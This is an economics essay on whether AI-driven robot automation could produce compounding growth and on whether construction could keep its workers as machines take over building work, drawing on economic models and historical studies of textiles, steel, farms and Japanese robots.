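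People would still do the physical work at first, with AI telling them how. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by making workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and by moving office workers into manual jobs. The guess looks high, because top firms may owe their lead to better equipment or easier customers, which other firms can't get from AI advice. In any case, this would be a one-time gain, because there is a limit to how well people can work. The gains start to compound when robots can do everything the workers did.

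Forethought makes two estimates of how quickly the number of robots could then double. The first compares what US manufacturers produce in a year (about $2.6 trillion of value added in 2022) with the physical capital they use ($5.4 trillion). If all that output were new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Robots could work at night, and AI might run the factories better, so Forethought reduces the estimate to a year or less.

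The second estimate, which Forethought trusts less, starts with a robot that costs $100,000. If it works day and night at twice the average worker's pace, it replaces six people who earn $40,000 each and pays for itself in five months. But making more robots would require new factories, and building them quickly is expensive, which lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years. Cheap AI engineers would shorten it to about a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years.

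Growth might also speed up, because manufacturers usually cut their costs as they gain experience. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three take 18 months in all and the three after that take nine months. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so a physical limit would stop the process first. Forethought suggests a final doubling time of days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Robots might take longer, because they would also have to build the industry that supplies them, including steelworks.

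### How fast could an economy copy itself?

A robot factory also needs steel, electricity and mines, and a power station produces much less per dollar of equipment than a machine shop does. Damon Binder has tried to account for the whole supply chain by calculating the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest rate at which an economy can reproduce its own capital if it reinvests all its output.

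In a hypothetical economy with free labour and two industries, steel and machines, each new machine contains one tonne of steel. Producing one tonne of steel a year takes one machine, and producing one new machine a year takes two. An economy with 300 machines can put 100 in steelworks and 200 in machine shops. The steelworks produce 100 tonnes, the machine shops turn it into 100 new machines, and the stock of machines grows by a third. The next year, 400 machines produce 133 more, another third. If 5 per cent of machines wear out each year, growth falls to 28 per cent.

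No other split produces as many new machines. With 200 machines in steelworks and 100 in machine shops, for example, the economy produces only 50 new machines, plus 150 tonnes of steel it can't use. But running every machine for twice as many hours would double the number of new machines.

With more industries, the calculation becomes a set of equations, one for each product:

Output = materials used up + worn-out capital replaced + g × capital in use

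The von Neumann rate is the largest g that satisfies all the equations. Binder solves them for 398 US industries, using official data on what each buys, what equipment and buildings it owns, and how quickly these wear out. He assumes no new technology apart from the robots and AI that replace workers.

| Assumptions, each added to the ones before | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---:|
| Labour is free and factories keep today's hours | 14 months |
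| Firms pay for robots and computing | 15 months |
| Factories run as hard as they could in a national emergency | 11 months |
| Mining gets harder, fossil fuels run down and construction takes time | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months |

The cost of robots hardly affects this calculation. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Even if robots cost ten times as much, and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the economy would double in just over two years at today's factory hours. But Binder's result depends on a much better robot than the painting robots Singapore's builders can buy today, which take six or seven years to pay for themselves.

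Construction delays matter more. In an economy that doubles every year, materials tied up for two years in an unfinished factory sit idle through two doublings. Binder assumes that, on average, equipment sits unused for one month and the materials in a structure for six. Since builders add materials gradually, a six-month average corresponds to about a year of building. This is fast by Western standards, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Structures make up about half of the capital this economy needs, so builders, whether human or machine, would be among its most important workers.

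Running out of metal looks less serious. Miners have to process more rock for each tonne of copper as they use up the best deposits, but Binder finds that harder mining of metals would slow growth only slightly. Plentiful aluminium can also replace copper in most wiring. Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. The economy would have to switch to solar or nuclear power, which would slow growth because both need more capital to produce the same energy.

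The last row of the table depends on how patient people are. If they invested only enough to replace worn-out capital and consumed the rest, nothing would compound. Binder thinks rivalry might keep investment high. If two equally large countries could grow this fast, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have twice the other's output after two years. That could plausibly motivate an arms race, but it is less clear why a peaceful country would want to double its heavy industry every year.

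Even with full automation, growth would start more slowly. The United States today resembles the toy economy with its machines in the wrong places, because it has many shops and offices but few foundries. Binder uses energy production as a rough measure of the economy's size, and estimates that the economy would first double in four to five years and double again about two years later. In his calculation, consumption never falls below today's level.

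### The case for a slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which growth produces more growth, but through ideas instead of robot factories. In what they call a flywheel, more output pays for more research, research produces better machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks.

Two things slow the compounding. Ideas get harder to find, so each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep ideas growing at the same rate. Every task is also needed, and one can't easily replace another (the elasticity of substitution is 0.3), so the tasks people still do limit how much the others can add to output. The economists assume that people get better at their tasks by only 0.5 per cent a year.

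They run the model with two speeds of machine improvement. In the first, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in the US private economy since 1950. Growth in income per person then rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 per cent.

In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points a year. Growth exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Unless some tasks always need people, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which means the model no longer applies. The simulation also starts with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual long-run rate, so it shows what would happen if the whole economy already resembled the computer industry.

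These dates come from the March 2026 draft. Jones presented new results in May, with slightly faster growth in the first case and much faster growth in the second. Bayesian Investor, discussing the newer draft, reports growth of 13 per cent by 2040 in the fast case. The elasticity is now 0.2, which on its own should slow growth, so other changes to the model must have outweighed it.

The distant future in these simulations depends on a single number, Φ, which measures how strongly each round of growth feeds the next. If Φ is above one, growth eventually explodes. If it is below one, growth settles at a steady rate:

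Long-run growth per person = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

In the March draft, Φ is 2.06 in the computer case and 0.95 in the historical one. With population growth of 1 per cent a year, a Φ of 0.95 implies long-run growth of 19 per cent, although the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate. A Φ of 0.90 would imply 9 per cent. If the population stopped growing, which is close to what some forecasters expect for the American workforce, long-run growth per person would be zero.

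Two months earlier, the economists had put Φ at 1.40 for the historical case, which implies explosive growth. Yet that version projected output only 19 per cent above trend in 2060, compared with 13 per cent in the March version. The slow start therefore seems much more robust than the model's projections for the next century.

### Does anything have to be left to people?

Both sides agree that growth would explode if machines could do every necessary task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, this happens because full automation turns the economy into the AK model with machines that keep improving. Binder accepts that slow growth is possible if full automation never happens.

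In the toy economy, a single task that still needs people can keep the gains from compounding. Suppose every new machine needs a human fitter, and there are only enough fitters for 100 machines a year. The stock of machines grows from 300 to 400, then to 500 and 600, so its annual growth rate falls from 33 per cent to 25 and then 20. Output still rises, but by a constant amount each year, and wear eventually stops the increase.

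Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about the last tasks: 3 per cent of tasks always need people, machines eventually do everything, or the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. In the historical case, the three paths are almost identical for the next 75 years, then diverge completely. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve.

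Binder replies that if machines can do 19 out of 20 tasks, everyone who worked on those 19 can move to the last one. That task then has 20 times as many workers, so output can rise twentyfold before the last task limits it.

Binder's arithmetic is sound, and even cautious, if workers can move to the tasks that remain. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, if tasks that account for 95 per cent of spending become infinitely productive, output is multiplied by 20^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.3, output is multiplied by only 3.6, much less than in Binder's estimate, but this calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, output rises by another factor of 20, or about 72 times in total. The gain falls to twentyfold only if tasks can't replace one another at all.

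Construction is a good test case because it provides only about one in twenty American jobs. If machines did everything else, the whole workforce could in principle become builders, which would multiply their number by 20. In practice, many people couldn't do the work, and an electrician takes four or five years to train. If only a quarter of the other workers switched, the number of builders would rise about sixfold. Output would also rise about sixfold if the elasticity of substitution were zero.

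A twentyfold gain is a level effect, but it is roughly as large as the gain the United States made over 150 years of growth at 2 per cent a year. If the economy doubled every 26 months, it would grow twentyfold in a little over nine years. A few tasks that permanently required humans would eventually stop the compounding, but they wouldn't prevent a decade of extraordinary growth.

How soon machines can do the other 19 tasks therefore matters more than whether they can ever do the last one. In Jones and Tonetti's historical case, machines initially take over 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, automating 95 per cent of them would take about 175 years, compared with about 75 years at the 4 per cent rate of the computer case. The pace rises during the simulations, but neither starts with a sudden advance such as a robot that can do most manual jobs.

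Bayesian Investor expects that kind of robot around 2030, and growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are things like energy instead of human labour. The main evidence is that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks on a computer, and Bayesian Investor expects physical tasks to follow. That is a big step, since a robot also has to cope with obstacles like mud on a site or a pipe behind a wall. Jones uses self-driving cars as a warning, because they are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for robot cars.

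There are also good reasons to think Jones and Tonetti's model is too slow. Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that it treats new ideas as improving machines across all tasks at once. But inventors have a strong incentive to work on whatever is holding everyone back, as British cotton makers did when yarn ran short. Coey also objects that the model has no digital workers, which firms could add much faster than people, and that AI might change how hard it is to find new ideas. Jones and Tonetti take such parameters from past data, and their measurements of automation stop in 2023. Coey admits, though, that suggesting improvements is much easier than building a model that includes them.

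The historical case looks like a poor guide to AI, which has improved so fast since 2023. The optimists' dates are no better supported, because they depend on a general-purpose robot that nobody sells yet.

### Gears, factories and chips

Even with a perfect robot design, manufacturers would still have to make millions of robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that they made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production has been doubling every six months, but most of the robots have been for research and marketing, so the trend may not last.

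A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when everything goes well, and two years or more in most Western countries. American manufacturers could convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The robot in Denain and Rivière's estimate needs six gearboxes of one type, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for at most 500,000 humanoids if none go to other uses. Robots with skilful hands would need far more. Tesla's latest design has about 50 actuators (motors that move joints) in each hand, which could triple the number of gears per robot. So the robots best suited to fine work such as wiring may also be the hardest to mass-produce.

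Manufacturers can make more gears. Denain and Rivière imagine that demand for robots suddenly becomes enormous at the end of 2027. They think that by the end of 2030, factories could certainly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. They base this partly on wartime production, which shows how fast factories can expand when money is not a constraint. Even so, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry during the Second World War. Their estimates leave out robots that help to build robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves.

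For construction, the lack of robots that can do the work is a much bigger problem than the shortage of gears. At 1.5 to 3 million robots a year, manufacturers could make one for each of the 8.4 million US construction workers in about three to six years, if every robot went to an American building site.

Chips may be harder to scale up than gears. Denain and Rivière note that gear makers work to tolerances of micrometres, while chipmakers work in nanometres and need clean rooms. Critics of Binder's calculation argue that the most advanced chip factories and their specialised machines could take too long to copy for the economy to double every year. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, so the economy could afford to spend far more on them. But he hasn't studied the question in detail, and the problem might not show up in his industry data, which average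 advanced chips with simple ones.

Permits and power connections can also slow growth. The power stations and grid lines for data centres can take six years to complete. If all structures took that long, and their materials waited three years on average, a simplified version of Binder's calculation would give a doubling time of about 22 months, compared with 11 without delays. Slow projects alone therefore wouldn't stop the compounding, but a fixed limit on construction would, because a region that allows only ten new factories a year can't add more, however many robots are ready to build them.

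Automation could also reduce the number of people who become experts. Suppose a trade has 300 experts who each work for 30 years, so ten retire each year and ten novices replace them. Firms take on novices partly because someone has to carry materials and do the simple jobs. If machines do those jobs more cheaply, firms might take on only five novices a year. Output rises at first, but after 30 years the trade has only 150 experts. If their work is the bottleneck, the early gain may turn into a loss. Software that teaches novices faster or guides them through difficult work could offset part of the loss, and the problem disappears if machines can do the experts' jobs too.

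### What if only construction were automated?

Automating construction alone would not make growth compound on either view. Construction workers earn about 3.6 per cent of US GDP. If machines did all their work and that income went to the machines' owners, capital's share of national income would rise from about 40 to 44 per cent. By the formula at the start of this section, a 10 per cent improvement in technology would then eventually raise output by only 18 per cent instead of 17.

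Jones and Tonetti's approach therefore implies a one-time gain in income, perhaps with a little more because cheaper laboratories and factories make research more productive. For construction to raise the growth rate for decades, its machines would have to keep improving for that long. Even then, the sectoral multiplier implies that raising construction's productivity growth to match the rest of the economy's would add only about 0.18 percentage points to annual growth.

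In Binder's view, cheap building would be worth more, because structures are half of what an automated economy has to reproduce. Robots could put up factories and power stations faster, and materials would spend less time in unfinished buildings. But the number of miners, machinists and lorry drivers would still limit how much the robots had to build with. That number can't double every year, so growth would soon slow, as it did in the toy economy when the fitters ran out.

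## When does a sector that automates keep its workers?

People often answer worries about construction jobs by saying that the world wants so many buildings that machines could do half the work and still leave jobs for everyone in the trade. The economist James Bessen makes a similar argument about industry in general in *Automation and jobs*. He calls fears of mass job losses misplaced, because major industries have often hired more people while they automated.

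A sector that automates can keep its workers, but only if lower prices bring in enough extra buyers. Construction would need a great many, because labour is only part of the price of a building.

### How much more would builders have to sell?

A sector's employment equals its output divided by its labour productivity. If machines halve the labour needed for each building, output per worker doubles, so the sector has to put up twice as many buildings to keep all its workers.

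Suppose 100 workers build 100 houses a year, which sell for $600,000 each. Site labour accounts for $180,000 of that, or 30 per cent. Machines then take over half the work at no cost. Labour falls to $90,000 a house, and if builders pass on the whole saving, the price drops by 15 per cent to $510,000. The 100 workers could now build 200 houses a year, so they would all keep their jobs only if the 15 per cent price cut doubled the number of houses people buy.

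The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1 per cent. Let a be the fraction of labour that machines remove from each building, and s the share of labour in the price. Labour per building is then multiplied by (1 − a), and the price by (1 − s × a). With a constant elasticity, employment holds up only if:

Elasticity ≥ ln(1/(1 − a)) / −ln(1 − s × a)

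The table gives the elasticity that builders would need.

| Work that machines take over | Labour is the whole price | Labour is 42% | Labour is 30% | Labour is 17% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 7.8 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 4.8 | 7.3 | 13.9 |

If labour makes up the whole price, halving the labour needed halves the price, and a demand elasticity of one is enough to keep employment unchanged. The other labour shares are the earlier estimates of 42 per cent for US construction as a whole, 30 per cent for site labour in a new house and 17 per cent for wages and benefits alone.

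The elasticity of demand required to keep the sector's workers rises as machines do more, because the price can't fall below the cost of everything other than labour. If labour is 30 per cent of the cost of a house, a house built with no labour would still cost 70 per cent as much as before.

Real machines also cost money. If a machine costs half as much as the labour it replaces, the price in the example falls by only 7.5 per cent, and the required elasticity rises from 4.3 to 8.9. In Jones and Tonetti's account, firms switch when machines and workers cost about the same. The price doesn't fall at that point, so the sector loses jobs without gaining buyers. Employment can recover only once the machines get cheaper.

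### How strongly do buyers respond?

American households respond to housing prices much less than this. Huang (2025), in *The Redistributive and Efficiency Effects of Property Taxation*, matched records of US property sales with the incomes that buyers reported on their mortgage applications. High prices may mean that people like an area, so Huang needed price differences with another cause. He used changes in the incomes of a household's neighbours, which affect local prices but, he assumes, not how much housing that household wants.

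Huang found that when the price of housing rises by 1 per cent, households spend 0.54 per cent more on it. They must therefore be buying about 0.46 per cent less housing, a price elasticity of about 0.46. In the example, a 15 per cent price cut would raise sales from 100 houses to about 108, and builders would need only 54 of their 100 workers. Even with an elasticity of one, a common assumption among economists, they would need only 59.

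The estimate mainly describes how much housing a household buys once it has chosen where to live. It leaves out adults who would move out of their parents' home if houses were cheaper, so demand for the number of houses could be more elastic. But that demand would have to be about nine times as elastic as the estimate to reach 4.3.

Builders also have to pass the saving on to buyers, which is unlikely where a town limits the number of new homes. *The Economic Implications of Housing Supply* (Glaeser and Gyourko, 2018) reports that in growing markets with light regulation, such as Atlanta, competition keeps house prices fairly close to the cost of building.

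Economists disagree about how much this distinction between cities explains. Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), in *Supply Constraints do not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*, found that between 2000 and 2020, a given rise in income predicted the same growth in house prices and the same growth in the number of homes across US cities, regardless of how flexible other economists had judged each city's housing supply to be. If this finding is right, a city's reputation for easy building is a poor guide to whether lower construction costs would lead to more building there.

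The optimists' best argument is that a small rise in the number of houses people want can require a lot of building. Suppose a town has 10,000 houses and builds 100 a year. If a price cut makes people want 7.8 per cent more housing, the town needs 780 extra houses. With half the labour automated, the same workers could build 200 houses a year instead of 100, and the extra demand would keep them all busy for almost eight years. After that, they would need to build only about 108 a year, and nearly half the jobs would go.

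The deportations under Secure Communities give a rough idea of how strongly demand for new homes responds to price over a few years. Builders in affected counties completed about a quarter fewer homes over four years, and new homes ended up 18 per cent more expensive. This implies an elasticity of about 1.7. If prices were only 9 per cent higher on average over the four years, the elasticity would be about 3.3. Both estimates are probably too high, since the counties also lost residents who would have needed somewhere to live.

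Demand for commercial buildings depends on what firms do inside them. Suppose a warehouse makes up 10 per cent of the cost of delivering goods, and labour makes up 42 per cent of the cost of the warehouse. Halving that labour makes the warehouse 21 per cent cheaper but deliveries only about 2 per cent cheaper. If the price elasticity of demand for deliveries is 2, customers order about 4 per cent more. The firm may also use more space per order, because space is now cheaper. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between space and other inputs, its total demand for warehouses rises by about 17 per cent, far short of the 100 per cent needed to keep every builder employed.

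Demand for data centres would have to respond even more strongly to lower prices to preserve jobs, because site labour is probably only 8 to 17 per cent of their full cost, including servers. Automating half of that labour would preserve employment only if the price elasticity of demand were between 8 and 17. Electricians may still have plenty of work on data centres, but because of rising demand for AI rather than cheaper construction.

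### What if buyers are already waiting?

All this assumes that builders now supply as many buildings as people want at today's price. If a lack of workers is holding them back, they can use machines to serve waiting buyers before anyone loses a job.

In a variation on the earlier example, 100 workers build 100 houses a year, but buyers want 130 at the current price and builders can't find anyone else to hire. Machines take over a quarter of the work, which lowers the price by 7.5 per cent. At Huang's elasticity, buyers now want about 135 houses. Each house takes three-quarters as much labour as before, so builders need 101 workers and keep all 100.

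If the machines take over half the work instead, buyers want about 140 houses, and builders need only 70 workers. Builders were short of workers in both cases, but machines that do half the work end the shortage and also displace 30 people. For builders to keep all 100 workers, buyers would have to want about 186 houses at the original price.

In August 2026, US contractors had about 3 openings for every 100 filled jobs. If those openings were all the unmet demand, which they probably aren't, machines could take over only 3 or 4 per cent of the work before employment began to fall.

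But queues usually shrink as prices rise, so a long shortage tends to make buildings more expensive rather than keep buyers waiting. Queues can last where prices or budgets are slow to adjust, as in public works. Elsewhere, machines might save on wages and also reverse price rises caused by scarce labour. Suppose they reversed an 18 per cent rise like the one after the deportations and took another 15 per cent off the price. Prices would fall by 28 per cent in total, and at Huang's elasticity people would want only 16 per cent more housing.

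The speed of automation matters as much as the size of the gap. If machines take 25 years to halve the labour needed for a building, the work required for the same output falls by about 2.7 per cent a year. In a trade where 3 per cent of workers retire each year, firms could manage this without layoffs by not replacing retirees. If the change took ten years, the work would shrink by 6.7 per cent a year, and retirements wouldn't cover it. Even in the slower case, where every bricklayer might keep a job until retirement, young people who would have become bricklayers would have to find other work.

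Rising incomes and a growing population would also have longer to create new demand. To fully offset the halving over 25 years, demand for buildings would have to grow by about 2.8 per cent a year. At Huang's elasticity, lower prices would add only about 0.3 percentage points of that. The rest would be hard to reach if income per person grew at its usual 2 per cent a year, because richer households spend a smaller share of their budgets on housing, as Huang also finds.

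### Cotton, steel and cars

In some industries, demand grew faster than productivity for decades. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) reports that labour productivity in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. This more than tripled the labour needed. Employment in steel and car making also grew for decades while productivity rose quickly.

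Employment then fell. From 1958 to 2011, the number of production workers dropped from more than 300,000 to 16,000 in American textile mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth, and from more than 500,000 to 100,000 in the primary steel industry.

Bessen explains both halves of this history with the idea that people value some uses of a product more than others. Someone might pay a lot for a first set of clothes but buy cloth for curtains only when it is cheap. When cloth is expensive, many people can't afford all the clothing they want, so a lower price increases demand a lot. Once nearly everyone has clothes and curtains, further price cuts hardly change how much cloth they buy.

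He assumes that competition sets the price of cloth at the wage divided by output per worker. Employment then changes according to a simple rule:

Percentage change in jobs = (price elasticity − 1) × percentage change in productivity

Faster automation creates jobs faster in a sector if the price elasticity of demand for its output is above one, but destroys jobs if it is below one. This holds for small changes and leaves aside the effect of rising incomes.

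To test the idea, Bessen assembled up to two centuries of data on yards of cloth, tons of steel and numbers of vehicles. He calculated consumption per person by adding net imports to domestic production and dividing by the population, then fitted a demand curve whose elasticity can change as productivity rises. His elasticity estimates for the beginning and end of each series show how saturated demand became.

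| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The model tracks the rise and fall of employment closely, though Bessen calls the elasticities "very rough". Incomes rose and prices fell over the same two centuries, so their effects are hard to separate. All three industries also became enormous, so they may give too optimistic a picture of what happens when a typical industry first automates.

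Trade explains only part of the later decline in jobs. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2017) attributes 71 per cent of the job losses in textiles between 1950 and 2011, and 80 per cent of those in steel, to productivity growing faster than demand. After 1995, faster productivity growth accounts for only about a third of the losses in textiles, because American clothing makers lost business to foreign competitors and bought less cloth.

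The early boom in these industries would be hard to repeat in construction. Bessen's rule has a threshold of one because he assumes that the price falls in proportion to labour per unit. He found this largely true in textiles and steel, where prices moved closely with wages divided by productivity. Materials and equipment were presumably also getting cheaper or being used more efficiently. But a robot that lays bricks doesn't make the bricks or the land cheaper. With labour at 30 per cent of the price, even the elasticities of early cotton and steel would be too low to offset a halving of labour per unit, and only the elasticity of early cars would be high enough.

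American demand for housing also looks more like demand for cotton cloth late in its history than at the start. Housing demand may be more elastic in poor countries, where many families can't afford a solid house. The claim that the world wants far more buildings is strongest there. But labour is also cheap there, which gives builders less reason to buy robots.

More recent evidence is more favorable for industries outside manufacturing. Bessen estimates that between 1984 and 2007, manufacturing industries with average computer use lost jobs about 3 percentage points a year faster than would be predicted with no computer use. In other industries, computer use was associated with slightly faster job growth. Those industries include construction, but they also include banks and hospitals, so their average is weak evidence about building sites.

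Bessen's argument also assumes that machines take over only part of a job, because if they do all of it, extra demand does not bring the workers back. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared largely because of automation. Bessen expected partial automation to remain the norm for only ten or twenty years, and warned that even during that period many workers would have to change occupation.

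### What happened where workers were scarce

The most direct test of gap-filling comes from American farms. From 1942 to 1964, agreements with Mexico let Mexican workers, known as braceros, take temporary jobs in the United States. At the programme's height in the mid-1950s, almost half a million came each year for the farm season. The Kennedy administration began to restrict the programme in 1962, and the Johnson administration ended it in December 1964, mainly to raise pay and create jobs for American farm workers.

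*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) uses records from government archives to compare states by how heavily they had relied on braceros. In a state where braceros had been 30 per cent of seasonal farm workers, a simple model predicts that farm wages would rise by about 12 per cent after they left. If farmers could buy more of the equipment they already used but not change their methods or crops, the predicted rise is about 3 per cent.

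The economists found that wages in states that had relied heavily on braceros rose no faster than elsewhere, and that the number of American seasonal workers didn't rise relative to other states. The same Mexican workers don't appear to have stayed on illegally, either. More than 99.5 per cent of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 registered their return to Mexico, and border arrests didn't jump in the years just after the programme ended.

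Farmers' response to the end of the bracero programme depended on whether a machine was ready. Tomato harvesters had been on sale since the late 1950s and roughly doubled each harvest worker's output, but few farmers used them while braceros were available. After 1964, Californian growers adopted them at once. Growers in Ohio, which the end of the programme hardly affected, made no sudden switch.

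Farmers had no comparable machine for most other crops that relied on braceros, such as lettuce, asparagus and strawberries. Clemens and colleagues examined six of these crops and found large, lasting falls in production of five in states that had depended more on braceros, relative to states that had depended less on them. They treat this evidence as suggestive, but it fits their wage results well.

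In tomato farming, machines filled a labor shortage that the government had created. They displaced few American workers, but they did work that the policy's supporters had intended for Americans. If a country removed migrant builders today, output would probably fall, as it did for strawberries, because machines for most building trades aren't ready. Builders mostly responded to the later deportations by building less.

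Ageing creates a shortage of workers more slowly. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) argue in *Demographics and Automation* that it encourages firms to buy robots because older workers tend to leave physical production jobs. They compared the change in the ratio of people over 56 to people aged 21 to 55 with the growth in industrial robots between 1993 and 2014. A 10-point rise in the ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of three per thousand over the period.

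Ageing alone explains about 35 per cent of the differences between countries in how many robots they adopted. Germany had 17.1 robots per thousand industrial workers in 2014, compared with 8.4 in the United States, and Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the gap would be half as large if the US population had aged like Germany's. They got similar results when they used birth rates from decades earlier to predict ageing, which makes it unlikely that robots caused the ageing, for instance by driving young workers abroad.

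Ageing countries seem to have adopted machines as workers became scarce. In these countries, output per worker rose faster in industries that were easy to automate than in others. Workers' share of income also fell more in those industries, although this result is clear on only one of the two measures of how easy they were to automate. So even when robots fill a labour shortage, their owners may receive much of the gain.

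The same research found that US areas whose industries were more exposed to robots lost more jobs and pay between 1990 and 2007, mostly among people aged 35 to 54. Older workers had mild losses, and those over 65 had none. The people most at risk were therefore still doing the physical work, not about to leave it. Even when an ageing workforce gives a country good reason to buy robots, the workers who remain can lose jobs and pay.

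Japan is the most encouraging case. Its strong demand for robots grew out of a post-war labour shortage, according to an explanation relayed by the think tank ITIF (2021). Robot makers also competed hard on price in the late 1970s and early 1980s as manufacturers tried to move people out of the harshest jobs, according to a summary from the Japanese research institute RIETI.

In *Robots and Employment*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022) studied how employment changed between 1978 and 2017 as robots got cheaper. They compared industries that use different kinds of robot, because some kinds fell in price faster than others. Welding robots became much cheaper, which helped car makers, while assembly robots, which electronics firms use more, did not. This comparison helps separate the effect of robots from that of a boom that leads firms to buy robots and hire people at the same time.

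When robots became 1 per cent cheaper for an industry, it used 1.54 per cent more of them and employed 0.44 per cent more people. Its output rose by about 0.62 per cent and its prices fell by about 0.26 per cent, though the price figure excludes electrical machinery, for which the data were unreliable. Dividing the output change by the price change gives a rough price elasticity of demand of 2.4. These manufacturers' customers therefore seem to have been responsive to price, as builders' customers would need to be for construction to keep its workers.

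Robots were a small part of these firms' costs, so a 1 per cent fall in their price can't by itself have made products 0.26 per cent cheaper. Adachi and colleagues think the price also reflects technical progress that let robots do more tasks. It might reflect other improvements in the same industries too, although the results held after controlling for trade and for investment in computers and innovation. The comparison covers only 13 broad industries.

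The 2022 version of the study concludes that the extra demand behind the jobs robots created in Japan came mostly from within the country, and it finds no sign that cheaper robots raised exports. The RIETI summary, which describes an earlier version, suggests that exports of cars and electrical goods may explain the new jobs. Domestic demand is more promising for construction, since builders can't export houses on any scale.

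In Japan, industries that gained cheaper robots grew enough to hire more people, though hours per worker fell. An extra robot per thousand workers raised local employment by 2.2 per cent, while the corresponding American estimate is a 1.6 per cent fall. Other places may have lost some of the jobs that these Japanese areas gained. Service firms near the new robots didn't lose workers to the factories, so RIETI's summary suggests that the robots acted "like magnets", keeping people in areas they would otherwise have left.

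## Have economies reabsorbed the workers whom industrial machines displaced?

The United States has reabsorbed its displaced factory workers, judged by the number of jobs. Factory employment fell from a peak of 19.5 million in 1979 to fewer than 13 million now, while the total number of jobs rose from about 90 million to about 158 million. Machines and imports both reduced factory work, but no lasting mass unemployment followed.

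But the population grew too, so there might have been even more jobs, or better paid ones, without the machines. These totals also don't show whether the people who lost factory work were the ones who found new jobs. To isolate the machines' effect, economists compare places, industries or firms that used many of them with others that used few.

### Why these comparisons can mislead

Suppose two towns have 1,000 jobs each. Factories in the first town install robots and cut 20 jobs. Their products become cheaper, people in both towns spend what they save, and each town gains 8 jobs in shops and restaurants. The first town now has 988 jobs and the second has 1,008.

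An economist who compares the towns correctly finds that robots reduced employment in the first by 20 jobs relative to the second. But the comparison leaves out gains that both towns share, so it overstates the country's loss, which is only 4 jobs. If the savings had created 12 jobs in each town, the comparison would still show a loss of 20, although the country would have gained 4.

The comparison can also understate the job losses if factories with robots win orders from factories in the second town, because some of the losses then happen in the town without robots.

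It is also hard to tell cause from effect. A struggling industry may buy robots to cut costs, and a booming one may buy them to keep up with orders. The main American and German studies address this by looking at which industries adopted robots in other rich countries. If car makers in France and Italy also bought many robots, then better robots are a more likely reason for American car makers' purchases than conditions specific to the American industry.

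### America lost jobs and Germany moved them

The best-known American estimates come from *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), which covers 722 commuting zones (areas where people both live and work) between 1990 and 2007. It counts only industrial robots, which are reprogrammable machines that can do several manual tasks without a human operator.

Nobody records how many robots each area has, so researchers estimated it from the local mix of industries. If a tenth of a town's workers make cars, and car makers across the country add 100 robots per thousand workers, the town counts as gaining 10 robots per thousand workers, regardless of how many robots its own factories bought.

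American firms added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. An increase of that size reduced the share of people with jobs in an area by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77 per cent, relative to other areas. That is about six jobs lost per robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot does the work of about three people, so much of the loss probably came from businesses whose customers had less to spend. Construction lost jobs too, even though hardly any of the robots were on building sites.

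To estimate national losses from local ones, the two economists used a model in which people everywhere benefit from cheaper goods and higher profits. Including these benefits roughly halves the estimated effect. One more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by about 0.2 percentage points, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42 per cent. The roughly 120,000 extra robots would therefore have reduced employment by about 400,000 jobs by 2007, or around 0.3 per cent of the total.

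Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that the national figure is less reliable than the local one. It depends, for instance, on their assumption that robots cut the cost of the tasks they take over by 30 per cent. The local result is better supported, because the areas that later gained the most robots had not been doing worse between 1970 and 1990, and leaving out Detroit makes little difference.

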